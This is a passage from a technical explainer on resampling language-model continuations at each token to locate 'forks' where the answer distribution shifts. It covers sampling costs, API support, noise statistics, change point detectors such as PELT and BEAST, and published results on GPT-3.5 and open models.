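| 1 | 4,500 | 337,500 | $0.68 |
| 1.5 | 6,750 | 506,250 | $1.01 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 675,000 | $1.35 |
| 3 | 13,500 | 1,012,500 | $2.03 |

The average number of branches is probably closer to 1.5 than 3. About half the tokens Wang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B were nearly certain, and such positions have only one branch.

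Input makes up the rest. If the question takes 100 tokens, the average request contains 175 input tokens, including the part of the base path already generated. With 1.5 branches, sending a separate request for each continuation adds about 1.2 million input tokens, for a total of 1.7 million tokens and $2.78. If one request can return all 30 continuations and the provider counts its input once, the total is about 550,000 tokens and $1.07.

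Bigelow and colleagues reported using about one million tokens, or $2, per path, which lies between these two figures. Their total of about $500 for 30 questions on each of seven tasks also comes to a little over $2 per path. Extracting the answers added little, since reading 6,750 texts of 250 tokens each costs about 13 cents at Gemini's price of $0.075 per million tokens.

The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer path has more positions to examine and each continuation is longer. A trace of 1,500 tokens would need 100 times as much output as one of 150, or about 50 million tokens at 1.5 branches per position. At GPT-3.5's price, that single response would cost about $100. Researchers therefore often resample reasoning models at each sentence instead of each token. Even so, the 2026 study generated 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions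 on two models, partly because it drew 200 continuations per branch for accurate reference curves.

A researcher who runs an open model can reduce the computation by storing the network's intermediate results. The continuations from one position all begin with the same text, so the model needs to process that text only once.

### Which interfaces still allow it

The complete method needs an interface that returns token probabilities and can continue text from any prefix. A list of the 20 most probable tokens is long enough to include every token with a probability of at least 5%, since no more than 20 tokens can each have that probability. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a working request for the top 20 tokens from a small GPT-4.1 model.

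GPT-3.5 met both requirements through OpenAI's Completions interface, which takes text and continues it. OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models on it. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI later scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and by November the model was no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. Outsiders can therefore probably no longer repeat the experiments on the original model. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

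The newer OpenAI models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still return token probabilities because they can run with reasoning turned off, unlike GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But OpenAI's guide describes no way to make any of these models continue a reply from a supplied opening, so a researcher can measure next-token entropy along a response but not resample from the middle.

Some models on Anthropic's API support "prefill", which means that if the last message in a request is a partly written reply, the model continues from its final word. Claude 4.6 and all later models lack this feature, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents.

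Reasoning is even harder to resample because OpenAI and Anthropic return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form. A developer can send the encrypted block back in a later turn, but cannot cut it off at a chosen token and ask for a different ending. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the developer has edited an earlier message before sending the block back.

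Open models still work for resampling, whether a researcher runs them directly or pays a hosting company. The Qwen3 blog post used the host Fireworks, which let the author fix the trace up to any token and resample the rest. Among companies that serve their own models, DeepSeek is an exception to the trend. The documentation of *deepseek-go*, an independent programming library, lists both reasoning and continuation from a prefix as features of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

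If an interface can continue a prefix but doesn't return probabilities, researchers can use a simpler version of the method. They sample continuations from the prefix without specifying the next token and count the answers, which gives an unbiased estimate of o_t. The Qwen3 blog post did this with 20 continuations at each token.

The simpler version gives noisier results for the same number of continuations. In the example of the two years, dividing 60 continuations equally between the branches gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, while drawing 60 without regard to the branches gives about 6. If an alternative token has a probability of 5%, only about three of 60 continuations drawn this way would contain it, too few to estimate the outcomes that follow it.

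## Telling a real shift from sampling noise

A graph of the outcome distribution is usually jagged because each point is estimated from a limited number of continuations. If the true chance of an answer is 50% at two neighbouring positions, sampling 30 continuations at each might give 40% at one and 60% at the other. Anyone searching for forks needs to know how large a jump chance alone can produce before treating a jump as real.

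### How far the estimates jump by chance

Each continuation either ends in a given answer or does not, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. If the true chance is p and there are S continuations, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / S)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.091 for 30 continuations, 0.035 for 200 and 0.016 for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. The error is smaller when one answer dominates. With 30 continuations, it is 0.040 at p = 0.95 and zero if p is exactly 0 or 1.

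A jump is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single estimate, which comes to 0.129 for 30 continuations. Large jumps are also more likely to occur by chance in a long response, because it has more pairs of neighbouring estimates. Suppose a response has 150 tokens and the probability of the leading answer stays at exactly 50%. The table shows how many of the 149 pairs of neighbouring estimates would differ by a given amount, on average.

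| Continuations per position | Jumps of 0.1 or more | Jumps of 0.2 or more | Jumps of 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77 | 23 | 4 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.01 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | almost none | almost none |

So with 30 continuations, a response with no real shift would show about four jumps of 30 percentage points or more. This is close to the worst case. The noise is smaller when the model is nearly sure of its answer. It is also smaller at positions with several branches, because each branch gets its own 30 continuations. With two equally likely branches, for example, the standard error falls from 0.091 to 0.065.

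Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that the plain average of the answers sampled at one position has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on those samples alone. Any further reduction has to use information from elsewhere, most obviously from neighbouring positions. Sun and colleagues combine each estimate with the one for the next reasoning step, which in their simulation made eight samples about as precise as ten. But the combination adds error if the true chance differs between the two steps. Using neighbouring estimates therefore works well where the outcome distribution is flat but badly at a fork, where an analyst most wants to measure.

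### Testing each token separately

The simplest test asks whether a jump is larger than noise would normally produce. Ko and colleagues used one in their search for "cliffs", the tokens at which the chance of a correct answer falls sharply. They drew 64 continuations at each position and counted a token as a cliff if the estimated drop exceeded

0.1 + 1.645 × SE of the difference

The first term excludes drops too small to matter. The second allows for noise, using 1.645 because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. Together they set the minimum drop between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on how close the estimates are to 50%.

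This is much stricter than judging by eye, but it tests every token separately, so noise would produce a false cliff in about half of 150-token responses that stayed at exactly 50%. The count also depends heavily on the first term, so a claim about how many forks a model has means little without the threshold. In the same data, Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs when that term was 0.1, 202 when it was 0.2 and 80 when it was 0.4.

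### The change point detector of 2024

Change point detection uses the whole series of estimates to detect shifts. It looks for positions where two different patterns, one before and one after, describe the series better than a single pattern does. A test that compares only neighbouring tokens ignores most of this evidence. If the estimates stay around 70% for 50 tokens and then around 20% for the next 50, the shift is clearly real, even if no single pair of estimates would prove it.

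Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian version in 2024. Few programs could handle several answers at once, so they began by reducing the outcome distribution to one number per position, its distance from the distribution at the start:

y_t = √( Σ_a [o_t(a) − o_1(a)]² )

The detector then divides the series y_t into segments and fits a straight line to each. A sloping line represents gradual drift, and a break between lines represents an abrupt change. Many divisions could fit the same data, so the program, BEAST, repeatedly draws a number of change points, their positions, the slopes and heights of the lines, and the amount of noise, favouring combinations that fit well. If 80% of the draws have a change at token 34, the posterior probability of a change there is 0.8. The draws also give a probability for each possible number of changes.

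Bigelow and colleagues counted a response as containing a change point if the probability of at least one change was more than 9 times the probability of none, which corresponds to a posterior probability above 90%. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds. Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors* that the two are equal only if the hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. The difference could be large here. BEAST's documentation on CRAN, the main archive of R software, gives a default range of 0 to 10 change points. If all eleven numbers were equally likely beforehand, the prior odds of at least one change would be 10 to 1, so posterior odds of 9 to 1 would be slight evidence against a change.

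BEAST also reported false change points when the outcome distribution hardly moved, because it rescales its input and so magnifies small fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the noise setting by hand and adding random noise to y_t with a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of 0.17. Two estimates of the same 50/50 distribution, each from 30 continuations, are about 0.15 apart on average, so the added noise was at least as large as the sampling noise. It would have suppressed false change points but also hidden small real shifts.

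A more basic problem comes from measuring everything relative to the start. Suppose a model begins evenly divided between A and B, becomes certain of A, and then switches to being certain of B. The distances are

from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0): √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1): √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

The switch from A to B is the largest change possible, yet y_t remains at 0.71, so the detector misses it. The same happens when the model starts with four equally likely options, because certainty in any of them gives a distance of 0.87. If the model had started certain of A, the same switch would have raised the distance from 0 to 1.41. Whether the detector finds a reversal therefore depends on what the model favoured at the first token. A detector that uses the counts of every answer avoids this problem.

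In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues also checked how many continuations the method needed. They detected nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 continuations per branch as with the full 30, and concluded that half as many continuations would have been enough. The comparison is limited because the smaller samples were subsets of the larger ones and shared their errors, and because two analyses can find the same number of change points at different tokens.

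### What happens with hundreds of continuations

The jaggedness has two possible explanations. It could be sampling noise, or the model could really be so sensitive that nearly every token moves the answer a little. Thirty continuations per branch can't distinguish these, but several hundred can. That was the purpose of *Forking Fast*, which Bigelow and colleagues published in August 2026. (Silico, an autonomous AI agent from the company Goodfire, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.)

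The study used tinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on which scores closely track scores on the much larger MMLU test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B each answered all 100 questions. The researchers drew 200 continuations per branch for every question, and 1,000 for two of them.

They measured noise by splitting the 1,000 continuations into separate groups of equal size S and comparing the groups' outcome distributions using total variation distance, the half-sum of absolute differences described earlier. If noise falls as 1/√S, a log-log plot of this distance against S should be a line with a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49, and the distances were within 2% of those in a simulation with purely random draws. For the full set of questions, the slopes were slightly shallower, between about −0.46 and −0.48.

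Independent draws from a fixed distribution must behave this way, whatever the model. The result therefore confirms that the continuations were sampled properly, with no hidden dependence between them, but it would have been much the same for a model that reacted to every token. The evidence about the model comes from the shape of the curves. With 1,000 continuations, the jitter between neighbouring positions mostly disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp changes. If each token had really moved the answer by several percentage points, those movements would have remained.

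The smoothest curves come from only two questions. For the other 98, two independent estimates from 200 continuations would differ by about 0.04 on average, so noise could hide real movements of one or two percentage points per token. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, but it does show that most of the jitter in earlier graphs was probably noise.

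### Smoothing the flat parts and keeping the forks

If the curve is flat between forks, continuations from neighbouring positions measure nearly the same thing, so an analyst can pool them instead of sampling more. The difficulty is to avoid pooling across a fork, so the estimator in *Forking Fast* first looks for change points and then smooths only between them.

It finds the change points with PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", an algorithm introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). PELT chooses the division into segments that minimises

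Σ C(segment) + β × (number of change points)

Here C measures how badly a single distribution describes all the answers in a segment, and β is a penalty for each additional change point. Without the penalty, the best division would put every position in its own segment. For answer counts, a natural choice of C is the multinomial cost

C = −Σ_a n_a ln(n_a / n)

where n_a is the number of continuations in the segment that end in answer a, and n is the total.

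Suppose there are ten positions with 30 continuations each, and every continuation ends in A or B. In the first five positions, 135 of the 150 continuations end in A, but in the last five only 45 of 150 do. As one segment, the data have 180 A's out of 300 and a cost of 201.9. Splitting them into two segments reduces the total cost to 48.8 + 91.6 = 140.4. This reduction of 61.5 exceeds a penalty of 10, so PELT would make the split at that penalty. If the counts were instead 78 and 72 out of 150, splitting would reduce the cost by only 0.24, and PELT would keep a single segment.

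The algorithm does not need to try every possible division. It works through the text from left to right and records the lowest cost F(s) of dividing everything up to position s:

F(s) = min over t < s of [ F(t) + C(t + 1 to s) + β ]

Here t is the last position before the current segment. The "pruning" in PELT's name is a rule for discarding values of t. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) explains that once a value of t gives a sufficiently worse division than the best one, no later data can make it the right place for the most recent change. According to *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), PELT finds the exact minimum whenever the penalty is proportional to the number of change points.

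The "linear time" in the name depends on new change points continuing to appear as the series gets longer, which is doubtful for a text with one or two forks. Otherwise the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the length, reaching roughly 11,000 for 150 positions. Even that takes negligible compute next to generating the continuations.

Within each segment, the estimator takes a weighted average of the answer counts at neighbouring positions, without averaging across change points. The weights follow a bell curve, so closer positions count more. If the curve has a standard deviation of 4 tokens, for example, the average is about as precise as pooling 14 positions equally. In the middle of a long flat segment, 30 continuations per position would then give about the precision of 425, and the standard error at 50% would fall from 0.091 to 0.024. Using a moving average instead of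 one value per segment lets the estimate follow slow drift.

The estimator uses cross-validation to choose the penalty, the width of the bell curve and the cost function, all of which affect the result. When each branch has 20 continuations, the estimator divides them into five groups of four, fits the model to 16 continuations and checks how well the fitted model predicts the other four. It repeats this for each group and keeps the settings that predict best. This step doesn't require a high-sample reference curve.

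### How much sampling it saves

Bigelow and colleagues compared the smoothed estimates with the curves from 200 continuations. The table shows how many times more continuations an analyst would have needed to reach the same average accuracy without smoothing.

| Continuations per branch | Llama, every token | Llama, every 4 tokens | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
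| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With 30 continuations per token, the smoothed curve was about as accurate as an unsmoothed curve with 220. Smoothing helps most when samples are few and positions are close together, because the estimates are noisy and each has many nearby positions to use. The benefit nearly disappears at 100 continuations per token.

Smoothing also changes how best to divide a fixed number of continuations among positions. Sampling more continuations at fewer positions gave better average accuracy without smoothing, but the two plans came out about equal once smoothing was applied. Bigelow and colleagues put the overall gain from smoothing at about 15 times within flat segments, but only about 4 times if the forks have to remain equally accurate.

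They then removed parts of the estimator to see which ones mattered. Smoothing without change points kept 93–96% of the improvement in average accuracy, but most positions are not near a fork, so this average barely reflects accuracy at forks. In one DeepSeek response, the bell curve blended the distributions on either side of a sharp change, and the error was 0.272 without segmentation, compared with 0.009 with it. Replacing cross-validation with fixed settings also reduced accuracy mainly near large forks, where it raised Llama's average error by 0.013. Using one value per segment instead of a moving average increased the overall error by only 0.002.

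### Where the smoothed curves fail

Smoothing does not improve the estimates near the largest forks. For this comparison, Bigelow and colleagues defined a fork as a place where the distribution moves by more than a set amount between neighbouring measurements. Near forks of at least 0.10, the smoothed estimates were better than the raw ones. At 0.15 they were no better, and at 0.20, a level that only 21 questions reached, they were slightly worse. This is probably because misplacing a large change even slightly causes a large error. If the chance of an answer drops by 0.6 and the estimator puts the change one token too late, the estimate at that token may be wrong by nearly 0.6, while the raw estimate from 30 continuations would typically be wrong by less than 0.1.

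The estimator's error bars are also much too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. One probable cause is that the calculation assumes that the neighbours' continuations come from exactly the same distribution and that the chosen change points are certain. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals, so a smoothed curve can't show on its own whether a shift is statistically significant.

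Smoothing cannot recover a fork that falls between widely spaced measurements. Near Llama's forks, the average error more than doubled as the interval grew from 4 to 16 tokens, then stayed near 0.16 at wider intervals, by which point the analysis had effectively missed the fork. The overall average error rose much more slowly, so an analyst who looked only at that figure could choose too wide a spacing.

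The researchers also found a software fault that could affect other work. They ran PELT with ruptures, a Python library for change point detection, and supplied their own multinomial cost function. The library accepts a custom function only if it belongs to a particular class. Otherwise, it uses a default cost based on squared differences and returns change points as usual, without a warning. The library's *Creating a custom cost function* gives the correct procedure.

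Switching to a squared-difference cost can cause errors if the penalty was meant for a different cost. In the numerical example, the split from 90% to 30% reduced the multinomial cost by 61.5. It would reduce a squared-difference cost by 0.9 if the series contained the share of A's at each position, and by 810 if it contained the number of A's out of 30. A penalty of 10 would then reject a real fork in the series of shares and accept splits caused by noise in the series of counts. The squared-difference cost can work well when the penalty is tuned to match. Bigelow and colleagues chose this combination deliberately, and the estimator kept at least 97% of its improvement.

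By default, the ruptures library considers only every fifth position as a possible change point, according to its *Pelt* documentation. A search can therefore miss the exact token that caused a shift unless the user sets "jump" to 1.

### A procedure for finding and confirming a fork

The number of continuations to sample should depend on the size of shift that matters and how many positions the analyst will search. The table gives the approximate number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a shift between two neighbouring positions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm across the whole search. These numbers are for probabilities near 50%, where sampling noise is greatest.

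| Real shift | Searching all 149 pairs | Testing one pair chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 continuations | 130 continuations |
| 0.3 | 130 continuations | 60 continuations |
| 0.5 | 50 continuations | 20 continuations |

Confirming a known candidate takes fewer than half as many continuations per position as searching for one, and it involves only two positions. It therefore makes sense to use few continuations in the search and the rest to confirm the candidates.

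An analyst might begin with a coarse scan of a 150-token response, drawing 30 continuations at every fourth token, or 1,140 in total if each position has one branch. Any two neighbouring positions whose estimated chances differ by at least 30 percentage points become a candidate shift. If the true chance stayed at 50%, this threshold would produce about one false candidate. It would detect a fall from 75% to 25% about 97% of the time, but a real shift of 30 points only a little more than half the time. To look for smaller shifts, the analyst can draw more continuations from the start or smooth the estimates before picking candidates.

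Another option is to divide the text repeatedly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, calls this "pivotal token search". The method compares the chance of success at the two ends of a segment, splits the segment if the difference is large enough, and repeats until it reaches single tokens. Finding one lasting shift among 150 tokens takes estimates at only about ten positions. But the method stops dividing a segment when the chances at its two ends are similar, so it finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

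Both kinds of scan miss a drop that recovers before the next measurement. When Ko and colleagues compared only the ends of 4-token blocks, they found 41% of the cliffs they had located by checking every token. With 32-token blocks, they found 35%. They attribute the misses mainly to recoveries within a block. Some of the missed cliffs may have been sampling noise, since an estimate that is low by chance is usually followed by a normal one. Even so, detecting brief dips requires measuring every token.

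Next, the analyst resamples densely, drawing 200 continuations at every position in the suspicious interval, including both ends. With 4-token spacing, that is five positions, or 1,000 continuations per candidate. This shows whether the shift happens at a single token or builds up over several. If the distribution drifts from 70% to 40% in steps of 7 or 8 points, the change found in the coarse scan is real, but the base path has no fork in that interval.

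The analyst then draws another 200 continuations at each of the two positions on either side of the apparent fork and counts only the new ones. This corrects for selection. A search for large shifts favors positions where sampling errors happened to push the two estimates apart, so the original estimates exaggerate the shift even when it is real.

Ko and colleagues counted a token as a cliff if it showed an apparent drop of at least 0.18. They then drew new continuations before and after the first cliff in each incorrect response. In six of 14 combinations of model and dataset on GSM1K and MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems, the average drop in the new samples was below 0.18. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K it was 0.02, though this figure covers only four responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average drops remained above that threshold, at 0.37 on GSM1K and 0.27 on MATH500.

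Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same need for repetition when searching for breakthroughs, the points where a model starts to solve a problem reliably. The initial test required at least three of four continuations to succeed, and a model with a 50% chance of success on each would pass it 31% of the time. Bulut therefore drew four more continuations for uncertain cases at the end of a trace and required six successes out of eight. This confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one model and rejected the only candidate for the other. But the eight included the original four, so a model with a 50% chance on each continuation that had already passed the first test would pass the combined one 39% of the time. The confirmation should therefore use only new samples, and more than four of them.

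With two candidates, the three stages take 1,140 + 2,000 + 800 = 3,940 continuations. Measuring all 150 positions with 30 continuations each would take 4,500 and leave the shifts unconfirmed. Using 200 at every position would take 30,000.

A shift can pass all these tests and still be an artifact of the token limit. Bulut limited continuations to 1,024 reasoning tokens, and one small open model, Ministral-3 3B, seemed to have clear breakthroughs partway through its solutions. With a limit of 4,096, it solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The apparent breakthroughs were the points at which the remaining work fit within the original limit. More samples would only have measured those points more precisely. Before attributing a confirmed jump to a token, an analyst should therefore repeat the test with a longer limit and read some of the continuations that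 gave no answer.

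## What resampling shows about path dependence

If several answers are possible when a model starts writing and only one remains when it stops, the outcome distribution must change along the way. Change alone is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on particular tokens. The size of the change at each token is more informative, because it shows whether the distribution shifts a little at every token or almost entirely at a few.

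### How much movement is unavoidable

As explained earlier, the outcome distribution before a token is the average of the distributions that could follow it. When a model samples its tokens, the expected chance of an answer after the next token therefore equals its chance now:

E[o_t+1(a) | text so far] = o_t(a)

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. The steps average zero whatever happened earlier, so they are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final value. For an answer that starts with probability p and must end at 0 or 1, this gives

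Σ_t E[(o_t+1(a) − o_t(a))²] = p(1 − p)

If an answer's probability starts at 0.4, its expected squared steps therefore sum to 0.24 for any model and any question. A hundred steps of about 0.05 would give that total, and so would a single jump, either up by 0.6 with probability 0.4 or down by 0.4 with probability 0.6. Experiments are needed only to find how the total is distributed over the text.

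Gradual movement of this kind involves many reversals. If every step is 0.05 up or down, a path of 100 steps covers a total distance of 5, compared with about 0.5 for the single jump. Even in texts that end correctly, about 44% of the steps taken when the chance is 0.4 would be downward.

The average does change if we look only at successful texts. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that among traces that reach the correct answer, the average chance of success never falls from one token to the next. The paper connects this with the idea that a reasoning trace accumulates evidence, but the martingale property is enough to produce it, and the same pattern would appear if coin flips determined the answer. If the chance starts at 0.4, its average among the successful traces at any later point is 0.4 plus the expected squared movement so far divided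 by 0.4. By the end, that is 0.4 + 0.24/0.4 = 1.

This accounting does not apply to a greedy path, which has no random draws to average over. An answer's probability could rise from 0.4 to 1 along such a path in 60 steps of 0.01, and the squared steps would sum to only 0.006. Bigelow and colleagues used greedy base paths in both 2024 and 2026, so their curves are not directly comparable with p(1 − p).

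A different martingale appears in work by Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. At each position they take a list with 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 for every other token, and subtract the model's probabilities. The running total of these prediction errors, M_t, has an expected value of zero, and its expected squared length is

E[‖M_t‖²] = E[ Σ_i (1 − p(x_i | earlier text)) ]

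Measurements on Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters closely matched the formula. This is expected because the formula holds for any program that samples from the probabilities it computes. The formula describes variation in wording and contains no information about answers. In the example of the British head of state, the even choice between "so" and "thus" adds 0.5 to the expected total. The choice of year adds 0.18, although only the year affects the answer.

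### Seven tasks on GPT-3.5

In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues looked for change points in greedy responses from GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions each. (HotpotQA may have had more, since they also mention about 18 questions at each of three difficulty levels.)

| Task | What the model must do | Responses with a change point | Where the changes fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | None |
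| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | Early and near the end |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | Middle and near the end |
| GSM8K | Solve word problems with free answers | 27% | Middle |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | Many near the end |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | Middle |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | Not reported separately |

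On average, about three responses in ten had a change point. The differences between tasks are imprecise. With 30 questions, an observed share of 43% is compatible with a true share of about 27% to 61%, and an observed share of 0% is compatible with a true share of up to 11%. The detector also misses some reversals and may have flagged too many changes, so the shares are better for ranking tasks than for measuring how common forks are.

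Changes in the middle of a response are better evidence of path dependence than changes near the end, because much of the text that follows depends on them. The misidentified actress in HotpotQA is an example. In many LastLetter responses, the outcome distribution stayed uncertain until the model spelled out the final answer, and then concentrated on that answer. The earlier text had not determined the answer, so these late changes hardly show early wording shaping a later result.

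On MMLU-12, a physics question, the outcome distribution was uncertain for a long stretch and collapsed late, at the first digit of the stated acceleration. GPT-3.5 had written out an equation for a gravitational acceleration that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option. But in the next sentence it wrote "a = 9.8 m/s²", the familiar figure for the Earth's surface. At the first digit, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

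In GSM8K-59, the word problem mentioned earlier, the late scores favoured 3,528 over the correct answer, 21. The outcome distribution changed sharply twice, each time at an opening parenthesis, and the correct answer disappeared partway through. The parentheses introduced details that the answer did not need, such as the unit "(kWh)". At the second one, after the words "weekly consumption", the leading answer was $3,528 if the model wrote the parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by". Since 504 is 24 × 21 and 3,528 is 7 × 504, the model may have wrongly multiplied by the hours in a day and the days in a week. If so, the parenthesis matters because of the calculation that tends to follow it, although a reader looking for important words would probably have skipped it.

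Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there, and the slight relation they did find was positive. Greedy decoding also makes it unlikely that forks happen because the model wrote an improbable token and went off course. The positive relation is a reason for caution about the exact locations of the change points, because a token that was nearly certain to appear can't shift the distribution much. Some of the reported changes at very probable tokens must therefore be noise or belong to a neighbouring token.

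### The tokens the model did not write

Change points show what happened along the text the model wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to measure the danger from tokens it could have written instead. At each position, the hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternatives that would greatly change the outcome distribution:

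h(t) = Σ p_t(w), over tokens w for which the distance between o_t,w and o_t,w* exceeds ε

Here w* is the token on the base path. The distance formula is the same as in the change point analysis, and the main results use ε = 0.6. With two possible answers, this means a shift of at least 42 percentage points.

Survival is the chance of getting through every position without drawing one of these alternatives. Its standard form is

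S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

Survival is normally calculated by multiplying together 1 minus the hazard at each token, so even small hazards accumulate. If the hazard is 1% at every token, survival after 150 tokens is 0.99^150, or 22%. The 2024 paper instead prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards. With hazards of 1%, that would give 0.99 after one token and 0.9999 after two, and the result could never fall as the text gets longer. The paper's survival curves fall steadily and drop sharply at large hazards, so they were presumably calculated with the standard formula.

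Mean survival to the end of the response ranged from 0.13 on MMLU to 0.33 on AQuA. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates from a single sample may be highly unstable. But survival along one path is not the chance that another response gives the same answer. Even when the model samples an alternative token that doesn't shift the distribution, it continues with a different text that has its own hazards. And after a shift, the model can still give the original answer.

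CoinFlip shows how far the two analyses can diverge. None of its responses had a change point, yet mean survival was only 0.20. Suppose the written token always leads to "no", while an alternative with a probability of 5% leads to "no" only half the time. The chance of "no" before the token is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

Thirty continuations are too few to distinguish a 5% hazard at one position from certainty, so the curve looks flat. Across 31 such positions, survival would still fall to 0.20.

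That explanation has a limit, though. Each time the model avoids a 5% hazard, the chance of "no" should rise by at least 2 points, so avoiding 31 of them should raise it by about 65 points. The detector allows for sloping lines, so it would not count a steady climb of that size as a change point. But Bigelow and colleagues describe most CoinFlip curves as static, with the answer certain from the beginning. A curve could stay flat despite so many hazards only if the harmless alternatives kept leading to "no" more reliably than the words the model wrote.

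Estimation error seems a more likely explanation for part of the low survival. The 2024 formula weights each continuation by its probability, so a single continuation can dominate a branch. If that happened in two identical branches where "no" had a true chance of 95%, the branches would appear to disagree 9.5% of the time. With 30 equally weighted continuations, they would almost never differ by enough to count as a hazard.

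Across all responses, the number of change points was almost uncorrelated with final survival. Bigelow and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods find different forks. But noise in either measure also weakens a correlation, so the result doesn't show how much each method adds.

### Longer traces and larger models

Bachmann and colleagues tracked the chance of a correct answer as six open models with up to 70 billion parameters worked on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. They sampled 128 continuations at each measured point. They kept only correct responses to problems the model did not always solve, and counted how many contained a sharp rise or a sharp drop in that chance.

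| Model | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% |

Because these traces all ended correctly, their chance of success had to rise somewhere. Bachmann and colleagues conclude from the sharp rises that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. The table supports this for many traces, but in four of the six models, fewer than half of the traces had a sharp rise. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama model had slightly more sharp drops than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 model had less than half as many.

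Their proof shows that the chance rises on average over many traces, so an individual trace can fall repeatedly without contradicting it. They describe these setbacks as surprising in light of the proof, but the monotonic traces are more unusual. Under sampling, a trace can climb steadily in small steps only if the rarer, larger falls never occur along the way.

Some of the steps that mattered looked trivial. In one problem about the length of a walk, Qwen2.5-1.5B set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which barely raised its chance of success. That chance rose sharply only when it substituted the speed into an equation it already had. In another case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace without making progress, then guessed the correct answer. Its chance of success stayed low until the guess, so a late jump can mean the model got lucky.

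The broadest survey covers sixteen open models of up to 34 billion parameters on four sets of science and mathematics questions. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled one trace per question and measured the outcome distribution every 16 tokens. To express how concentrated the movement is, they use

PR = (Σ J_k)² / (K · Σ J_k²)

where J_k is the total variation distance between neighbouring measurements and K is the number of steps. The score is 1 if every step is the same size and 1/K if all the movement happens in one step.

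Each estimate uses only 16 continuations, which makes this measure hard to trust. If the true distribution stayed at 50/50, neighbouring estimates would still differ by 0.14 on average, and a long series of such errors would score about 0.64. Noise therefore makes movement look more evenly spread than it is. Short traces also have a high minimum score, because K is small. The model-and-task combinations with the shortest traces averaged only 56 tokens, or about four steps.

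Their finding about when answers settle is more useful. They count a trace as committed once one answer reaches 80% and stays there. About 64% of the variance in the timing was between individual traces from the same model on the same task, though some of that must be noise. A model therefore has no single point at which it settles on an answer. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, was associated with earlier commitment and less movement. Greater size had a weaker effect in the same direction, and a higher temperature delayed commitment.

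Their traces could not exceed 600 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. Bulut shows why this matters by comparing each partial trace with a fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens. With this control, most of the apparent transitions within traces turned out to be effects of the token limit.

### Which sentences change the answer

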